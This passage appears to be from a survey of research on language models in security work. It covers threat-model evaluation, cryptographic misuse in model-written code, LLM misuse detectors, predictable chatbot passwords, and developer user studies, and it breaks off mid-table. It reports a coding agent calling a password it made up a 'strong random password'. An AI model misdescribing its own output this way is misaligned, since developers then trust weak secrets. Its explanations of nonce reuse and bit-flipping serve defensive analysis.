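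Even a perfect match can be useless to the developer who has to act on it. Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues make this objection in their workshop slides, *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*. They propose that a useful description should identify the design flaw and a remedy, argue why the threat matters, and fit the system. A traditional tool might report only that a user can be spoofed, whereas a language model can describe an attacker holding a good photograph of the user up to the face recognition camera, which gives the developers something concrete to test.

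Some of the other examples in the slides only sound specific. In ChatGPT's output, one threat was that attackers could repeatedly try different feature vectors, the lists of numbers that a program extracts from a face, and the recommended defence was to limit attempts. This is standard advice about password guessing with a biometric term added. STRIDE-GPT, a tool that prompts a model for threats, listed logging all login attempts as a threat, although logging is a defence. The slides don't show how common such entries are.

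### Known vulnerabilities as the answer key

Experts can overlook threats or describe them at different levels of detail, and a model that finds something extra may get no credit for it. To avoid these problems, *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) used programs deliberately built with security flaws. AzureGoat, a cloud application, had 7 known vulnerabilities in the test, and VulnBank, a mock bank with an AI customer service assistant, had 63.

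The researchers tested their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which runs on GPT-5, against Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool. Both tools were given diagrams and descriptions of the applications, but not the lists of vulnerabilities. An expert then counted a vulnerability as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

| Application | Tool and input | Known vulnerabilities covered |
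|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | ThreMoLIA | 7 of 7 |
| AzureGoat | Microsoft's tool | 4 of 7 |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, basic input | 46 of 63 (73%) |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, with extra documentation | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, with still more documentation | 52 of 63 (83%) |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, both documented versions merged | 58 of 63 (92%) |
| VulnBank | Microsoft's tool | 35 of 63 (56%) |

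Across both applications, Adamov and colleagues report 93% for the best version of ThreMoLIA and 56% for Microsoft's tool. The best version had extra documentation and combined two sets of output, so 46 against 35 on VulnBank is a fairer comparison. Even that may favour ThreMoLIA, because the researchers ran it three times per configuration and combined the results, but don't specify how. If they pooled the threats from all three runs, ThreMoLIA could identify each vulnerability in any of three runs, while Microsoft's tool had only one.

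Merging lists can't lower this score. If one list covers 54 vulnerabilities and another covers 52, the merged list covers at least 54, however many bad entries it contains. Adamov and colleagues didn't count false positives. A language model removed the threats it classified as hallucinated, and the researchers treated the rest as valid because there is no upper limit to the number of valid threats. A generous expert might also count a broad entry, such as "attackers may bypass authorization", as covering several vulnerabilities.

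Still, some of the gap is probably real. Microsoft's tool covered every flaw in session management (how a site keeps track of logged-in users) and in the code that runs in the browser, but it missed all ten flaws in the AI assistant, which the best versions of ThreMoLIA found. A language model could plausibly have this advantage over a fixed library of threats.

The results also cast doubt on using such a library to produce the reference. *Auspex* (2025) says that the makers of ThreatModeling-LLM, a system for banks, used Microsoft's tool to generate the threats for 50 example systems, and that experts then approved them. An expert checking a finished list can remove a wrong entry fairly easily but may not notice a missing one.

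A list of known vulnerabilities is also incomplete. It includes only the flaws that somebody planted or discovered, whereas a threat model should also cover attacks that the program already resists, so that nobody removes the defence later. Some threats aren't software flaws. If the organisers of a public lottery can choose the beacon minute after seeing the numbers, they can rig the draw even if the program runs exactly as written. A model could find every vulnerability on the list and still miss a threat like this.

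Adamov and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5 may have seen the two applications in training, so they renamed both. This prevents the model from recognising them by name, but it might still recognise their designs. They plan to measure precision, analysts' effort and time in later tests, and to include more applications.

### An expert's reading

A good expert can notice faults that no coverage score would reflect. In May 2026, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack criticised a threat model that he attributes to Claude Opus 4.7. The threat model came from a screenshot in a Tom's Hardware article about prompts for GPT-5.4, so the attribution relies on his word. The prompt asked for an audit of a small program's code, with a threat model that explained the risks and a fix for each weakness.

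The answer named five weaknesses, including passwords stored as plain text and a database query that an attacker could manipulate. It then listed "assets at risk" and "likely attackers". Shostack's main complaint is that the list of assets mixes different kinds of things. The file with users' accounts is a target, unsafe deserialization (rebuilding program objects from data that an attacker may have altered) is a way in, and leaked secrets are a result. He asks why running an attacker's code is listed as an asset, and whether deserialization is the only danger to the system's integrity.

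The choice of heading matters because someone who treats deserialization as one item to protect may fix that function and assume that the system's integrity is taken care of. Starting with integrity would lead them to ask what else could damage it. Shostack also objects that the answer starts with assets and attackers instead of his four questions. That objection is weaker, because a team could begin with assets and still arrive at a good threat model.

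He doesn't dispute the five weaknesses. If the program had come with a list of known vulnerabilities, the answer he calls a bad threat model might have scored well against that list. Finding flaws in finished code and reasoning about a system are different tasks, and the prompt asked for both.

Shostack's review covers one answer that a journalist had published, and no second expert marked it independently. He also has a commercial interest in his conclusion that developers need to know some threat modeling, since he sells training and the post advertises two of his courses. Not all his interests favor that conclusion, though, because he is on the advisory board of IriusRisk, whose threat modeling product includes AI assistants. He praises them in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service*.

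In the same post, he doubts that chatbots will soon produce decent threat models, but concedes that using one might still improve a product's security compared with no threat modeling, or with threat modeling by untrained people. Many small teams have no expert to ask, so this comparison may matter most to them. He also expects a carefully tuned and tested set of prompts to do far better than casual chatting, which a poor answer to a journalist's prompt doesn't rule out.

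### Newer models and working teams

No published test of complete threat models seems to cover the language models released in late 2026. Adamov and colleagues used GPT-5, and *ThreatForest* (July 2026), a paper on a tool that builds trees of possible attacks, used only Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both models came out in 2025. ACSE-Eval tested even older models, so its low scores on techniques and weakness codes don't show the limit of what current models can do.

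*ThreatForest* also shows how researchers are replacing the expert reader with models. A panel of models scored the tool's output for seven sample applications, and a further check was designed to challenge the panel's scores. An independent grader from another model family came within one level of the panel on 97.6% of judgments. That is a loose standard, because two graders who used only the top two levels would always meet it, even if they never gave the same score. The researchers warn that the graders may share blind spots with the model that wrote the threats.

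There is even less evidence on whether any of this helps a team build a safer system. *Auspex* reviewed earlier tools and found that none of the studies showed whether working threat modelers considered them valuable. Later studies have also mostly scored the documents. Shostack's concession is plausible but untested, since nobody seems to have published a comparison between products from teams that threat model with a language model's help and products from similar teams that do no threat modeling.

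## Testing for misused cryptography

Many programmers now ask a language model to write the code for a defence chosen in a threat model, such as encrypting a file. A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the programming language, but it doesn't check whether the code meets the conditions a cryptographic primitive needs to be secure. Ordinary tests don't check this either. A program that encrypts a message, decrypts it and gets the original back will pass, even if an attacker could read the message just as easily.

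### Three flaws in code that works

Nonce reuse is probably the hardest flaw to see. Many ciphers use the key and the nonce to generate a long string of bits, the keystream K. They combine it with the message M by XOR (written ⊕), which gives 0 where two bits are equal and 1 where they differ. The encrypted text is C = M ⊕ K. If a program encrypts two messages with the same key and nonce, both get the same keystream, and anyone who intercepts them can calculate

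C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (M₁ ⊕ K) ⊕ (M₂ ⊕ K) = M₁ ⊕ M₂

The keystream cancels out, so an attacker who knows or guesses one message can work out the other without the key. In the widely used cipher AES-GCM, reuse also lets an attacker recover the key used to detect tampering and then forge messages, as Elsayed, Fulton and Yang explain in *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026).

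A fixed key is one written into the source code. It can have the right length, and the encryption works, but anyone who can read the code has the key.

Missing authentication means the program hides a message but doesn't detect changes to it. With the XOR method, flipping a bit of the encrypted text flips the same bit of the message. In the usual text encoding, the characters "1" and "9" differ by one bit, so an attacker who knows where the amount appears in an encrypted payment order can turn 100 into 900 without knowing the key. An authenticated cipher prevents this by adding a checksum that depends on the key, called a tag, and rejecting any message whose tag doesn't match.

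### How often people make these mistakes

Human programmers also misuse cryptography. Elsayed and colleagues report that Egele and colleagues (2013) examined 11,748 Android apps and found that 10,327 (88%) misused at least one cryptographic function. Since one misuse is enough for an app to count as faulty, the figure isn't directly comparable with the error rate for short programs that each do one thing.

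Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models*, cite a more comparable number from a study of over two thousand open-source Java projects. The average project used Java's standard cryptography library 3.9 times, and 2.5 of those uses (64%) were misuses.

Such rates also depend on what the researchers count as misuse. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) examined 9,403 servers that connect language models to outside tools, and found misuse in 19.7% of those that use cryptography. That is far below 88%, but the two figures come from different software, programming languages and detection rules, so the difference doesn't show that programmers have improved.

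### The same Java tasks for GPT-4 and GPT-5.5

Mousavi and colleagues wrote 48 programming tasks for five Java security libraries, covering jobs such as encryption, secure connections and fingerprint login. In September 2023, they gave each task to GPT-4 thirty times. The prompts didn't ask for secure code, because ordinary developers often don't think about it. Of the 946 programs that compiled and used the right library, about 70% misused it. The rate was 85% for secure connections and 62% for the cryptography library, close to the 64% in human projects.

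Many programs had a fixed key, in one case the text "ThisIsASecretKey". Most programs for ordinary encryption used ECB mode, which encrypts each block of a message separately, so identical blocks produce identical output and patterns remain visible. Java defaults to ECB when a program doesn't name a mode, so a model can make this mistake by omission.

Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, gave 36 of the same tasks, those on cryptography and secure connections, to GPT-5.5 and to Llama 3.3, an older open model. They report three numbers. If N is the number of attempts, V the number of valid programs (those that compile and use the right library), and M the number of valid programs with a misuse, then

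- validity = V ÷ N
- misuse rate = M ÷ V
- usable share = (V − M) ÷ N

When the prompt didn't mention security, GPT-5.5 wrote 1,019 valid programs in 1,080 attempts, and 373 of those programs (36.6%) contained a misuse. This is a clear improvement on GPT-4, whose results on the two libraries work out to a misuse rate of roughly two thirds. GPT-5.5 produced a usable program, meaning one that was valid and free of misuse, in 59.8% of its attempts. The usable share matters because a model could lower its misuse rate by failing to produce a program whenever the task is hard.

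| What the model received with the task | GPT-5.5 misuse rate | Llama 3.3 misuse rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.6% | 58.5% |
| A general instruction to write secure, modern code | 17.7% | 53.3% |
| Reference material picked by the best of four search methods | 5.6% | 25.8% |
| Reference material picked by a researcher | 9.1% | 21.5% |
| Only descriptions of known misuses | 0% | 29.5% |

The zero is less impressive than it looks because GPT-5.5 had in effect seen the marking scheme. Lu and colleagues took the descriptions from the same list of misuses that they used for marking, and they acknowledge that the result can't show whether the model would avoid other flaws.

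GPT-5.5 made no detected mistakes in public-key encryption, digital signatures or random numbers. It did much worse at turning passwords into keys, storing keys and setting up secure connections. These tasks involve several decisions that the request doesn't mention, such as how many times to repeat a hash to slow down guessing. The researchers turned off the model's reasoning and didn't let it compile and correct its code, so the 36.6% is an error rate for first drafts. A current coding agent might do considerably better.

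Both studies used CryptoGuard, a static analyser (a program that examines code without running it). On one set of test cases, every alarm it raised was correct, but it found only 49% of the misuses. Mousavi and colleagues removed false alarms by hand and looked for misuses that it had missed. In the newer study, one researcher read every valid program, which must have been around 20,000, before seeing CryptoGuard's results, and then re-examined the programs where they disagreed. No second person marked any of the programs independently.

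The newer study's list of 13 misuses also has gaps. It covers predictable starting values for one older encryption mode but not nonce reuse in authenticated ciphers or missing authentication, so a program with either flaw could pass as clean.

### Asking for secure code

Manolov, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CIPHER*, designed a benchmark to measure how much the wording of a request matters. It has 150 Python tasks, such as encrypting and storing a message, and each comes in three versions that differ only in their security guidance:

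- The insecure version encourages a plausible shortcut, such as "for compatibility, disable certificate validation", which turns off the check on a server's identity.
- The neutral version asks for production-ready code and gives no security guidance.
- The secure version requires good practice and forbids known mistakes, for example by demanding a fresh nonce for each message.

Seven models answered each of the 450 prompts five times. GPT-4o then checked the code for 58 types of flaw and had to quote lines as evidence for each finding. It judged every answer several times, and the majority verdict counted. The table shows the share of answers with at least one flaw.

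| Model | Insecure wording | Neutral wording | Secure wording | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 68.8% | 64.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 65.3% | 73.6% | 73.7% | 70.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.9% | 90.2% | 88.2% | 89.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.9% | 85.7% | 78.5% | 80.7% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 84.5% | 71.3% | 72.8% | 76.2% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 62.9% | 53.7% | 51.3% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B | 81.7% | 76.1% | 73.3% | 77.1% |
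| All seven | 76.9% | 74.2% | 71.7% | |

Asking for secure code lowered the overall rate by only 2.5 percentage points from the neutral wording. Each model's figure for one wording comes from 750 answers, which would give a sampling error of about 1.6 points if the answers were independent. The error is likely larger because the answers include five to each prompt, so many of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

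Manolov and colleagues built each task around one target flaw. The secure wording often discouraged that flaw, but the same program frequently contained another that the prompt hadn't mentioned. A model told not to use a fixed starting value might generate a random one and still leave out authentication. The researchers tentatively suggest that models satisfy the stated requirement without checking whether the whole design is secure. Their way of counting flaws makes this easy to see, because an answer with one flaw counts the same as an answer with three, so a prompt that removes two of three flaws doesn't change the rate of flawed answers.

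In the Java study, by contrast, a short general instruction to write secure code halved GPT-5.5's misuse rate. This may be partly because GPT-5.5 is newer than any model in CIPHER, as the same instruction barely helped the older Llama 3.3. CIPHER's neutral prompt also already asks for production-ready code, so the two studies have different baselines. Finally, the Java study's instruction warned against "insecure or outdated algorithms and modes", which describes several of the 13 misuses the study covered, whereas CIPHER's judge could mark an answer down for any of 58 flaws.

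CIPHER's ranking of the models may be misleading. Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, a small and old model, scored 33 points better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. A stronger model may write longer programs, with more places for a flaw or a false alarm, but the paper doesn't report program length. Some of the 58 types are also fairly minor, such as keeping a password in memory longer than necessary, and the rates don't account for severity.

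To test the judge, the researchers checked 210 of its verdicts by hand and found a precision of 87%, a recall of 85% and a kappa of 0.77. The sample covers 1.3% of the 15,750 judged answers. The researchers report 9.33%, which is its share of one model's 2,250 answers. The audit probably compared something with more than two possible values, perhaps the type of flaw, rather than the yes-or-no verdicts in the table, because with an accuracy of 86% on yes-or-no decisions, kappa could be no higher than about 0.72.

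Manolov and colleagues argue that the judge's errors affect the absolute rates more than the comparisons, because the same judge marked every model. That holds only if the judge makes mistakes equally often on each model's code. They concede that GPT-4o might share blind spots with the two other OpenAI models. The judge also can't find flaws that appear only when a program runs.

Changing a model's internal activity can also make the code it writes safer. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026) used 48,000 pairs of programs that do the same job, one with a safe choice and one with a misuse. The researchers recorded a model's internal activity on both programs in each pair, subtracted one from the other, and extracted a single direction for each model from the differences. Adding this direction to the model's activity while it wrote code raised the share of safe choices by 5 to 15 points across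 five models. This suggests that the models already represent some of the difference between safe and unsafe use, even when they write the unsafe version. But the study checked only one specified choice in each program, so, as in CIPHER, the rest of the program could still be flawed.

### Two ciphers in Rust

Elsayed and colleagues focused on two authenticated ciphers, AES-256-GCM and ChaCha20-Poly1305, in the programming language Rust. Rust's compiler is unusually strict and checks that the key and the nonce are the right size, but it can't detect a reused nonce. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek Coder each answered each of four kinds of prompt ten times per cipher, producing 240 programs.

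Only 56 of the programs compiled. The rate was highest for a bare request (21 of 60) and lowest (4 of 60) for a prompt that first made the model answer three questions, including what the cipher's most critical security requirement was. Most of the failures with this prompt came from calls to functions that the paper classes as non-existent, such as `generate_nonce`. But one of the programs that compiled uses a function of that name, so some of these failures may have come from a missing import or the wrong form of a real call.

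The paper reports vulnerabilities in 32 of the 56 programs that compiled (57%). However, all 32 were flagged for the same medium-severity problem, a shortcut that makes the program crash when a cryptographic operation fails. An attacker could use it to shut down a service by sending a malformed message, but not to read anyone's data. Only two programs (3.6%) had a critical flaw, a fixed key in one and a reused nonce in the other.

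In the nonce reuse example, the code clearly breaks a condition given in the model's own answer. The program came from the prompt with the three questions, which the researchers say the models answered correctly. It generated a nonce with a secure random generator and then used it for two encryptions. Both seem to encrypt the same message, so XORing the ciphertexts would reveal nothing new here, though an attacker might still be able to forge messages. A developer who copied the pattern for two different messages would expose both.

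These rates are very uncertain. The researchers set the models' randomness to zero, so ten answers to one prompt may be nearly identical. All 20 of DeepSeek Coder's programs that compiled came from two combinations of prompt and cipher, and all ten programs compiled for each. The 56 programs may therefore include far fewer distinct ones.

CodeQL, a general-purpose static analyser, missed both critical flaws. It raised two false alarms, both about a program that created a nonce filled with zeros and overwrote it with random bytes on the next line. This is standard practice in Rust, but CodeQL reported a fixed value. The result covers only one tool with its standard rules, and the researchers note that custom rules for nonce reuse might do better.

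The researchers' own analyser found the two critical flaws by searching the code for nine suspicious patterns. They validated it on six short examples and on 20 cases translated from a Java benchmark, where it found 14 of 18 misuses. It missed keys that reach the cipher through an intermediate variable. It raised no false alarms, but only three of the 26 test programs were secure, so there were few chances for one. The researchers checked every flaw it reported in the models' programs by hand, but they don't describe reading the unflagged programs in full, where any missed flaws would be. A program that downloads its key from NIST's public randomness beacon and generates only the nonce securely would probably match none of the nine patterns.

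### Models as detectors

Language models can also check existing code for misused cryptography. In *Beyond Static Tools*, Masood and Vargas Martin (2024) compared GPT-4o-mini with CryptoGuard and other static analysers, and *Beyond Rules* (2025) extended the comparison to more models. They used three sets of Java programs labelled as misuse or safe: CryptoAPI-Bench, the OWASP Benchmark, and 30 cases from MASC, which disguises misuses so that static analysers often miss them.

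GPT-4o-mini reportedly beat the static analysers on CryptoAPI-Bench and MASC but lost to CryptoGuard on the OWASP Benchmark. The number of safe programs it recognised is a more accurate guide to its performance than these rankings.

| Test set | Misuses caught by GPT-4o-mini | Safe programs it cleared | Its F1 score | F1 score for always answering "misuse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoAPI-Bench | 141 of 144 | 0 of 37 | 87.6% | 88.6% |
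| MASC | 29 of 29 | 0 of 1 | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| OWASP Benchmark | 477 of 477 | 0 of 498 | 65.7% | 65.7% |

GPT-4o-mini didn't label any of the safe programs as safe. On two of the test sets it did exactly as well as a program that always answers "misuse", and on CryptoAPI-Bench it did slightly worse. It had the highest F1 score on CryptoAPI-Bench only because four fifths of the cases were misuses, so a detector that always answers "misuse" scores well. CryptoGuard's F1 score on that set was lower (84.8%), but it correctly labeled 18 of the 37 safe programs as safe. On the OWASP Benchmark, where about half of the programs were safe, CryptoGuard caught 437 of the 477 misuses with only 27 false alarms.

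Masood and Vargas Martin explain that GPT-4o-mini often recommended good practice even when nothing was wrong, then labelled the program a misuse. They still consider the model promising because missing a real flaw is worse than raising a false alarm. But flagging every program doesn't help a developer find the flawed ones. Llama 3.0 and Claude 3.5 Haiku also flagged every safe program in smaller samples, while Gemini 1.5 Flash correctly identified a few as safe.

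They also scored how useful the models' explanations were, counting an explanation as "actionable" if it contained a word such as "should", "must" or "not". By this rule, a sentence that only says the code does *not* follow good practice is actionable. One explanation correctly identified the weak cipher and the lack of any check to keep it out, but failed because it contained none of the listed words. A score like this measures wording and is weak evidence that the advice would fix the problem.

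All of these models date from 2024, so the results don't describe what current models can do. *Evaluating Cryptographic API Misuse Detectors for Go* (2026) similarly reports that in earlier comparisons, language models covered more kinds of misuse than static analysers but raised more false alarms. The model-based system in *CryptoScope* (2025) found nine previously unknown cryptographic flaws in 20 open-source projects. A detector that always answered "misuse" couldn't do that, because each flaw has to be confirmable in the code. The usefulness of such a system also depends on how many false leads people have to check for each real flaw.

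### Passwords that only look random

A language model can also misuse randomness without writing any code. *Vibe Password Generation*, a study published by the security company Irregular in February 2026, gave Claude Opus 4.6 the prompt "Please generate a password" in 50 separate conversations. The passwords looked strong, usually with 16 characters that mixed letters, digits and symbols. But the 50 conversations produced only 30 different passwords, and one of them appeared 18 times.

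A good password generator makes every character equally likely. A language model instead picks each next piece of text from a very uneven set of probabilities. Irregular measured the difference as entropy, which for one character is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possible character. With 70 equally likely characters, H is log₂ 70, or about 6.13 bits. Because more than half of Claude's passwords began with the same letter, the first character had only 2.08 bits.

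| Model | Length | Entropy if truly random | Estimated entropy | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 characters | about 98 bits | about 27 bits | How often each character appeared at each position in 50 passwords |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 characters | over 120 bits | about 20 bits | The probabilities that the model itself gave for each character of one password |

An attacker needs about a million guesses to cover 20 bits. That takes seconds if they have stolen a database of passwords stored as fast hashes and can guess without limit. Popular strength meters missed this weakness and rated one of Claude's passwords at about 100 bits, because they score the characters in a password and don't account for how often the model repeats it.

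Even 27 bits may overstate the passwords' strength. Adding up the entropy of each position treats the characters as independent, but in these passwords one character often determines the next. Entropy is also an average over all the passwords, while an attacker would try the most common one first. In this sample, that guess would have been right 36% of the time. The GPT-5.2 estimate is also rough, because it comes from one answer.

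Raising Claude's temperature, which controls how varied its output is, didn't help much. When Irregular raised it from 0.7 to the maximum of 1.0, the most common password still appeared twice in ten tries. Gemini 3 Pro warned against using its password, saying that the password had passed through servers. The advice was right, but that reason wouldn't persuade someone who trusted the servers.

A commenter on Schneier's blog post *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords* (2026) asked when a good model would know to get its randomness from the operating system. Irregular's tests of coding agents, which can run programs, suggest that some already did, though not reliably. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually ran a proper random generator when asked to "generate" a password, but invented the password itself when asked to "suggest" one. OpenAI's Codex also sometimes invented a password and described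 it as a "strong random password".

Developers may not know that an agent has chosen a password for them. With some agents, asking for a "secure" database server often led to a properly generated password, while asking without that word could lead to a configuration file containing one the agent made up. Irregular searched the code-sharing site GitHub for character sequences typical of Claude and Gemini passwords and found dozens of matches.

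## Testing whether readers notice the errors

A developer who knows that a chatbot made up a password can replace it, but one who thinks a proper generator produced it will leave it in place. Similarly, most wrong security advice wastes only a little time if the reader notices the error. Otherwise the error goes into the product, where a broken defence often looks just like a working one until somebody attacks it.

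The harm therefore depends on two rates:

share of answers that mislead = share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers that readers accept

Suppose one model gets 20% of its answers wrong and readers catch three quarters of the errors, so 5% of its answers mislead them. A second model gets only 10% wrong, but its errors are so plausible that readers catch just a quarter of them, so 7.5% of its answers mislead them. The second model would score higher on a test that measures only whether answers are correct, but its users would be worse off.

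Testing whether readers notice the errors requires human participants. In one kind of study, researchers give people a task with or without a model's help, check how secure the result is, and ask the participants how secure they think it is. In another, they show people a mix of true and false claims and record which ones they accept.

### Professional developers and two Java tasks

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) studied what developers do with an assistant's code, two years after testing GPT-4's unedited code. They recruited 44 professionals through the website Freelancer and gave each of them two Java tasks. One was to open a secure connection to a server. The other was to let a desktop program count unread emails using Google's version of OAuth, a standard that lets a program read someone's account data without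 learning the password.

Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and the other without any AI tool. The researchers balanced the order of the tasks and which task came with Copilot. Developers had two hours in total, could search the web, and were told that the researchers would check their code for security. Two reviewers looked for known misuses in every program that worked or nearly worked, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.97.

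Copilot helped people finish. Everyone completed the connection task, in an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without. On the harder OAuth task, 20 of 22 developers produced working code with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without it.

None of the programs was fully secure in either condition. In the connection task, 18 of 22 developers with Copilot and 19 of 22 without it allowed outdated versions of the encryption protocol, mostly by choosing one or by not specifying a version. Nobody checked that the certificate belonged to the intended server, so an attacker with a valid certificate for another site could have impersonated that server. In the OAuth task, nobody used either of two standard safeguards that tie Google's reply to the session and the program that requested it.

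Mousavi and colleagues conclude that Copilot didn't significantly improve security and that it added no risk in this setting. The second conclusion is weaker than it sounds because every program in both groups failed, so the overall pass rate couldn't show a difference in either direction. The misuses that did vary between groups were too rare to support a firm conclusion. For example, two developers without Copilot wrote code that accepted any certificate, compared with one who used it.

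After each task, the developers rated the statement "I believe that I solved this task securely". The counts below combine both tasks and come from the percentages in the paper.

| Response | With Copilot | Without Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Agree or strongly agree | 31 of 44 | 31 of 44 |
| Neutral | 10 of 44 | 5 of 44 |
| Disagree or strongly disagree | 3 of 44 | 8 of 44 |

So about 70% were wrongly confident, with or without Copilot. Fewer people said they doubted their code when they had Copilot, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Five of the eight doubters without Copilot were doing the OAuth task, which most people in that group didn't finish, so they may have doubted their code simply because it didn't run.

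Only seven of the 44 developers mentioned security in their prompts to Copilot, and five of those had copied the words from the task description. One of the other two asked for a security review of a working OAuth program and received several recommendations but didn't apply them. The other told Copilot to act as a security expert. Copilot's first answer contained all three misuses that the researchers found in the connection task, including code that accepted any certificate. It included a note to replace that code before real use. When the developer asked it to double-check, Copilot fixed the certificate problem.

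The researchers then reopened 38 of the chat sessions and asked Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices. In the connection task, it corrected the protocol version in 13 of 14 cases. It added the missing check on the server's name in 42% of cases and recommended the check in 45% of the rest, but did neither in about a third of all cases. For OAuth, it warned about secrets stored in the code but never mentioned the two missing safeguards. A developer who asked for such a review could reasonably become more confident in a program that still had serious security flaws.

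Copilot ran on GPT-4o, a model older than the study, and a current assistant would probably write better code. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 did much better when the prompt asked for secure code, but few of these professionals asked for it.

### Why earlier coding studies disagree

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known evidence that assistants make people overconfident. The researchers randomly gave 33 of 47 participants, mostly students, access to OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model. The other 14 worked without it. Both groups could use the web. The table shows how many solutions had no security mistakes.

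| Task | With Codex | Without Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only from a permitted folder (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

One participant missed an error in an encryption program that Codex wrote. The code used an authenticated cipher correctly but didn't return the tag that reveals tampering, so the participant assumed the tag wasn't needed. Another participant said they trusted the model because "it used library functions", which is close to trusting advice because it names real tools.

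On every task, the people with Codex rated their solutions as more secure, on average, than the people without it. Participants whose solutions were insecure also trusted the model more than those whose solutions were secure. On the signing task, average trust was 3.53 for insecure solutions and 1.0 for secure ones, but the 1.0 is a single answer because only one person in the Codex group (3%) signed securely. The difference in trust has the same direction on all five tasks, which is better evidence than the size of any one gap.

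The finding that Codex made code less secure is also less certain than its fame suggests. When Perry and colleagues combined the tasks and controlled for experience and security training, the effect had a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Encryption showed the clearest effect of any single task, but that effect was no longer significant after a correction for testing several tasks.

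The paper's text and table also give different figures for the database task. In the text, 7% of the group without Codex wrote code that an attacker could exploit through the database query, against 36% with Codex, and the difference is reported as significant (p = 0.041). The table gives 21% for the group without Codex, and only that figure makes that group's percentages add up to 100%. With 21%, the same type of test gives a p-value of about 0.3.

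*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) found little harm from a model's code suggestions. The 58 participants, nearly all students, had two weeks to write a shopping list program in C, half of them with suggestions from a smaller Codex model. The researchers mainly looked for memory errors, because C lets a program write past the end of the memory set aside for a text, which attackers can often exploit.

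Sandoval and colleagues used a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use for side effects. It tests whether a new treatment is worse by more than a margin fixed beforehand, here 10%, rather than whether two groups differ at all. If unaided programmers made 10 serious errors per thousand lines, the assisted group would pass with a true rate below 11. The assisted group passed, which is stronger evidence than a failure to find a difference. But the margin is a judgement, as the researchers acknowledge, and an organisation with more to lose could reasonably choose a smaller one.

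They also traced the assisted group's bugs and found that people had written 63% of them, while 36% were already in suggestions that people accepted. Whether 36% is a lot depends on how much of the code came from suggestions. One student submitted a Codex suggestion unchanged. It passed the basic tests, but a long item name would have overrun the memory set aside for it. The length limit was near the top of the same file, where a careful reader could have found it.

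Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023), in *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, found a possible security benefit from using Copilot. Their 25 participants, again mostly students, solved two problems in C, one with Copilot and one without. They scored each solution by the percentage of vulnerabilities it avoided from a list of possible ones. On the easier problem, the median score was 81.8 in both conditions. On the harder one, it was 54.2 with Copilot and 41.7 without. That difference is one and a half vulnerabilities out of twelve, and it wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.36).

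Asare and colleagues suggest that people under pressure stop looking for a secure solution and settle for any solution, while the security of Copilot's suggestions stays about the same. That would explain a benefit only on hard problems, but the study had so few participants that the benefit may not be real. On the harder problem, people with Copilot were more confident than people without it. Their scores were also slightly higher, so this isn't the misplaced confidence that Perry and colleagues describe.

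Much of the disagreement disappears when the tasks are separated by language. Both studies that found little or no harm used only C, and in the study by Perry and colleagues, the C task was the one where Codex didn't seem to hurt. The worst results in that study came from encryption and signing in Python, where the model chose a library or cipher and the user had to know whether the choice was sound. In C, people make plenty of memory errors even without a model. Model strength doesn't explain the pattern, because Perry and colleagues used a more capable Codex than Sandoval and colleagues did and got worse results.

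The instructions may also matter. Asare and colleagues told participants, aloud and in writing, to write secure code, whereas Perry and colleagues only described the problems as security-related. But Mousavi and colleagues also announced a security check, and none of their professionals passed it. The studies' standards differ too much for a direct comparison, since a program with one missing safeguard fails in the 2026 study but would lose only a few points under Asare and colleagues' scoring.

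### Telling real threats from false ones

Readers of a threat model can't run it to see whether it fails, as they could with code. *AI And the TMM*, a set of slides from a talk on AI in threat modeling, calls confident but incorrect threats a silent failure and warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough thought. Shostack + Friends quote a student on one of their courses: "Before this course, I would have accepted this as a good threat model!" The quote comes from an advertisement for the course, so it is weak evidence of how often people accept flawed threat models.

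Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, designed an experiment to measure whether readers notice the errors. Before collecting the main data, they published the plan and a pilot on 41 master's students who had received four and a half hours of training. Each student read about two ordinary tasks, updating a code repository on GitHub and starting a program on the cloud platform Kubernetes, and then judged ten threats for each. Half of the threats were real and half were bogus.

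The students worked in four groups, with a chatbot (GPT-3.5 Turbo), a data flow diagram, both or neither. The last column of the table shows the number of real threats they accepted plus the number of false ones they rejected. A student who guessed would score about 10.

| What the group had besides the description | Real threats accepted (of 10) | False threats accepted (of 10) | Correct verdicts (of 20) |
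|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
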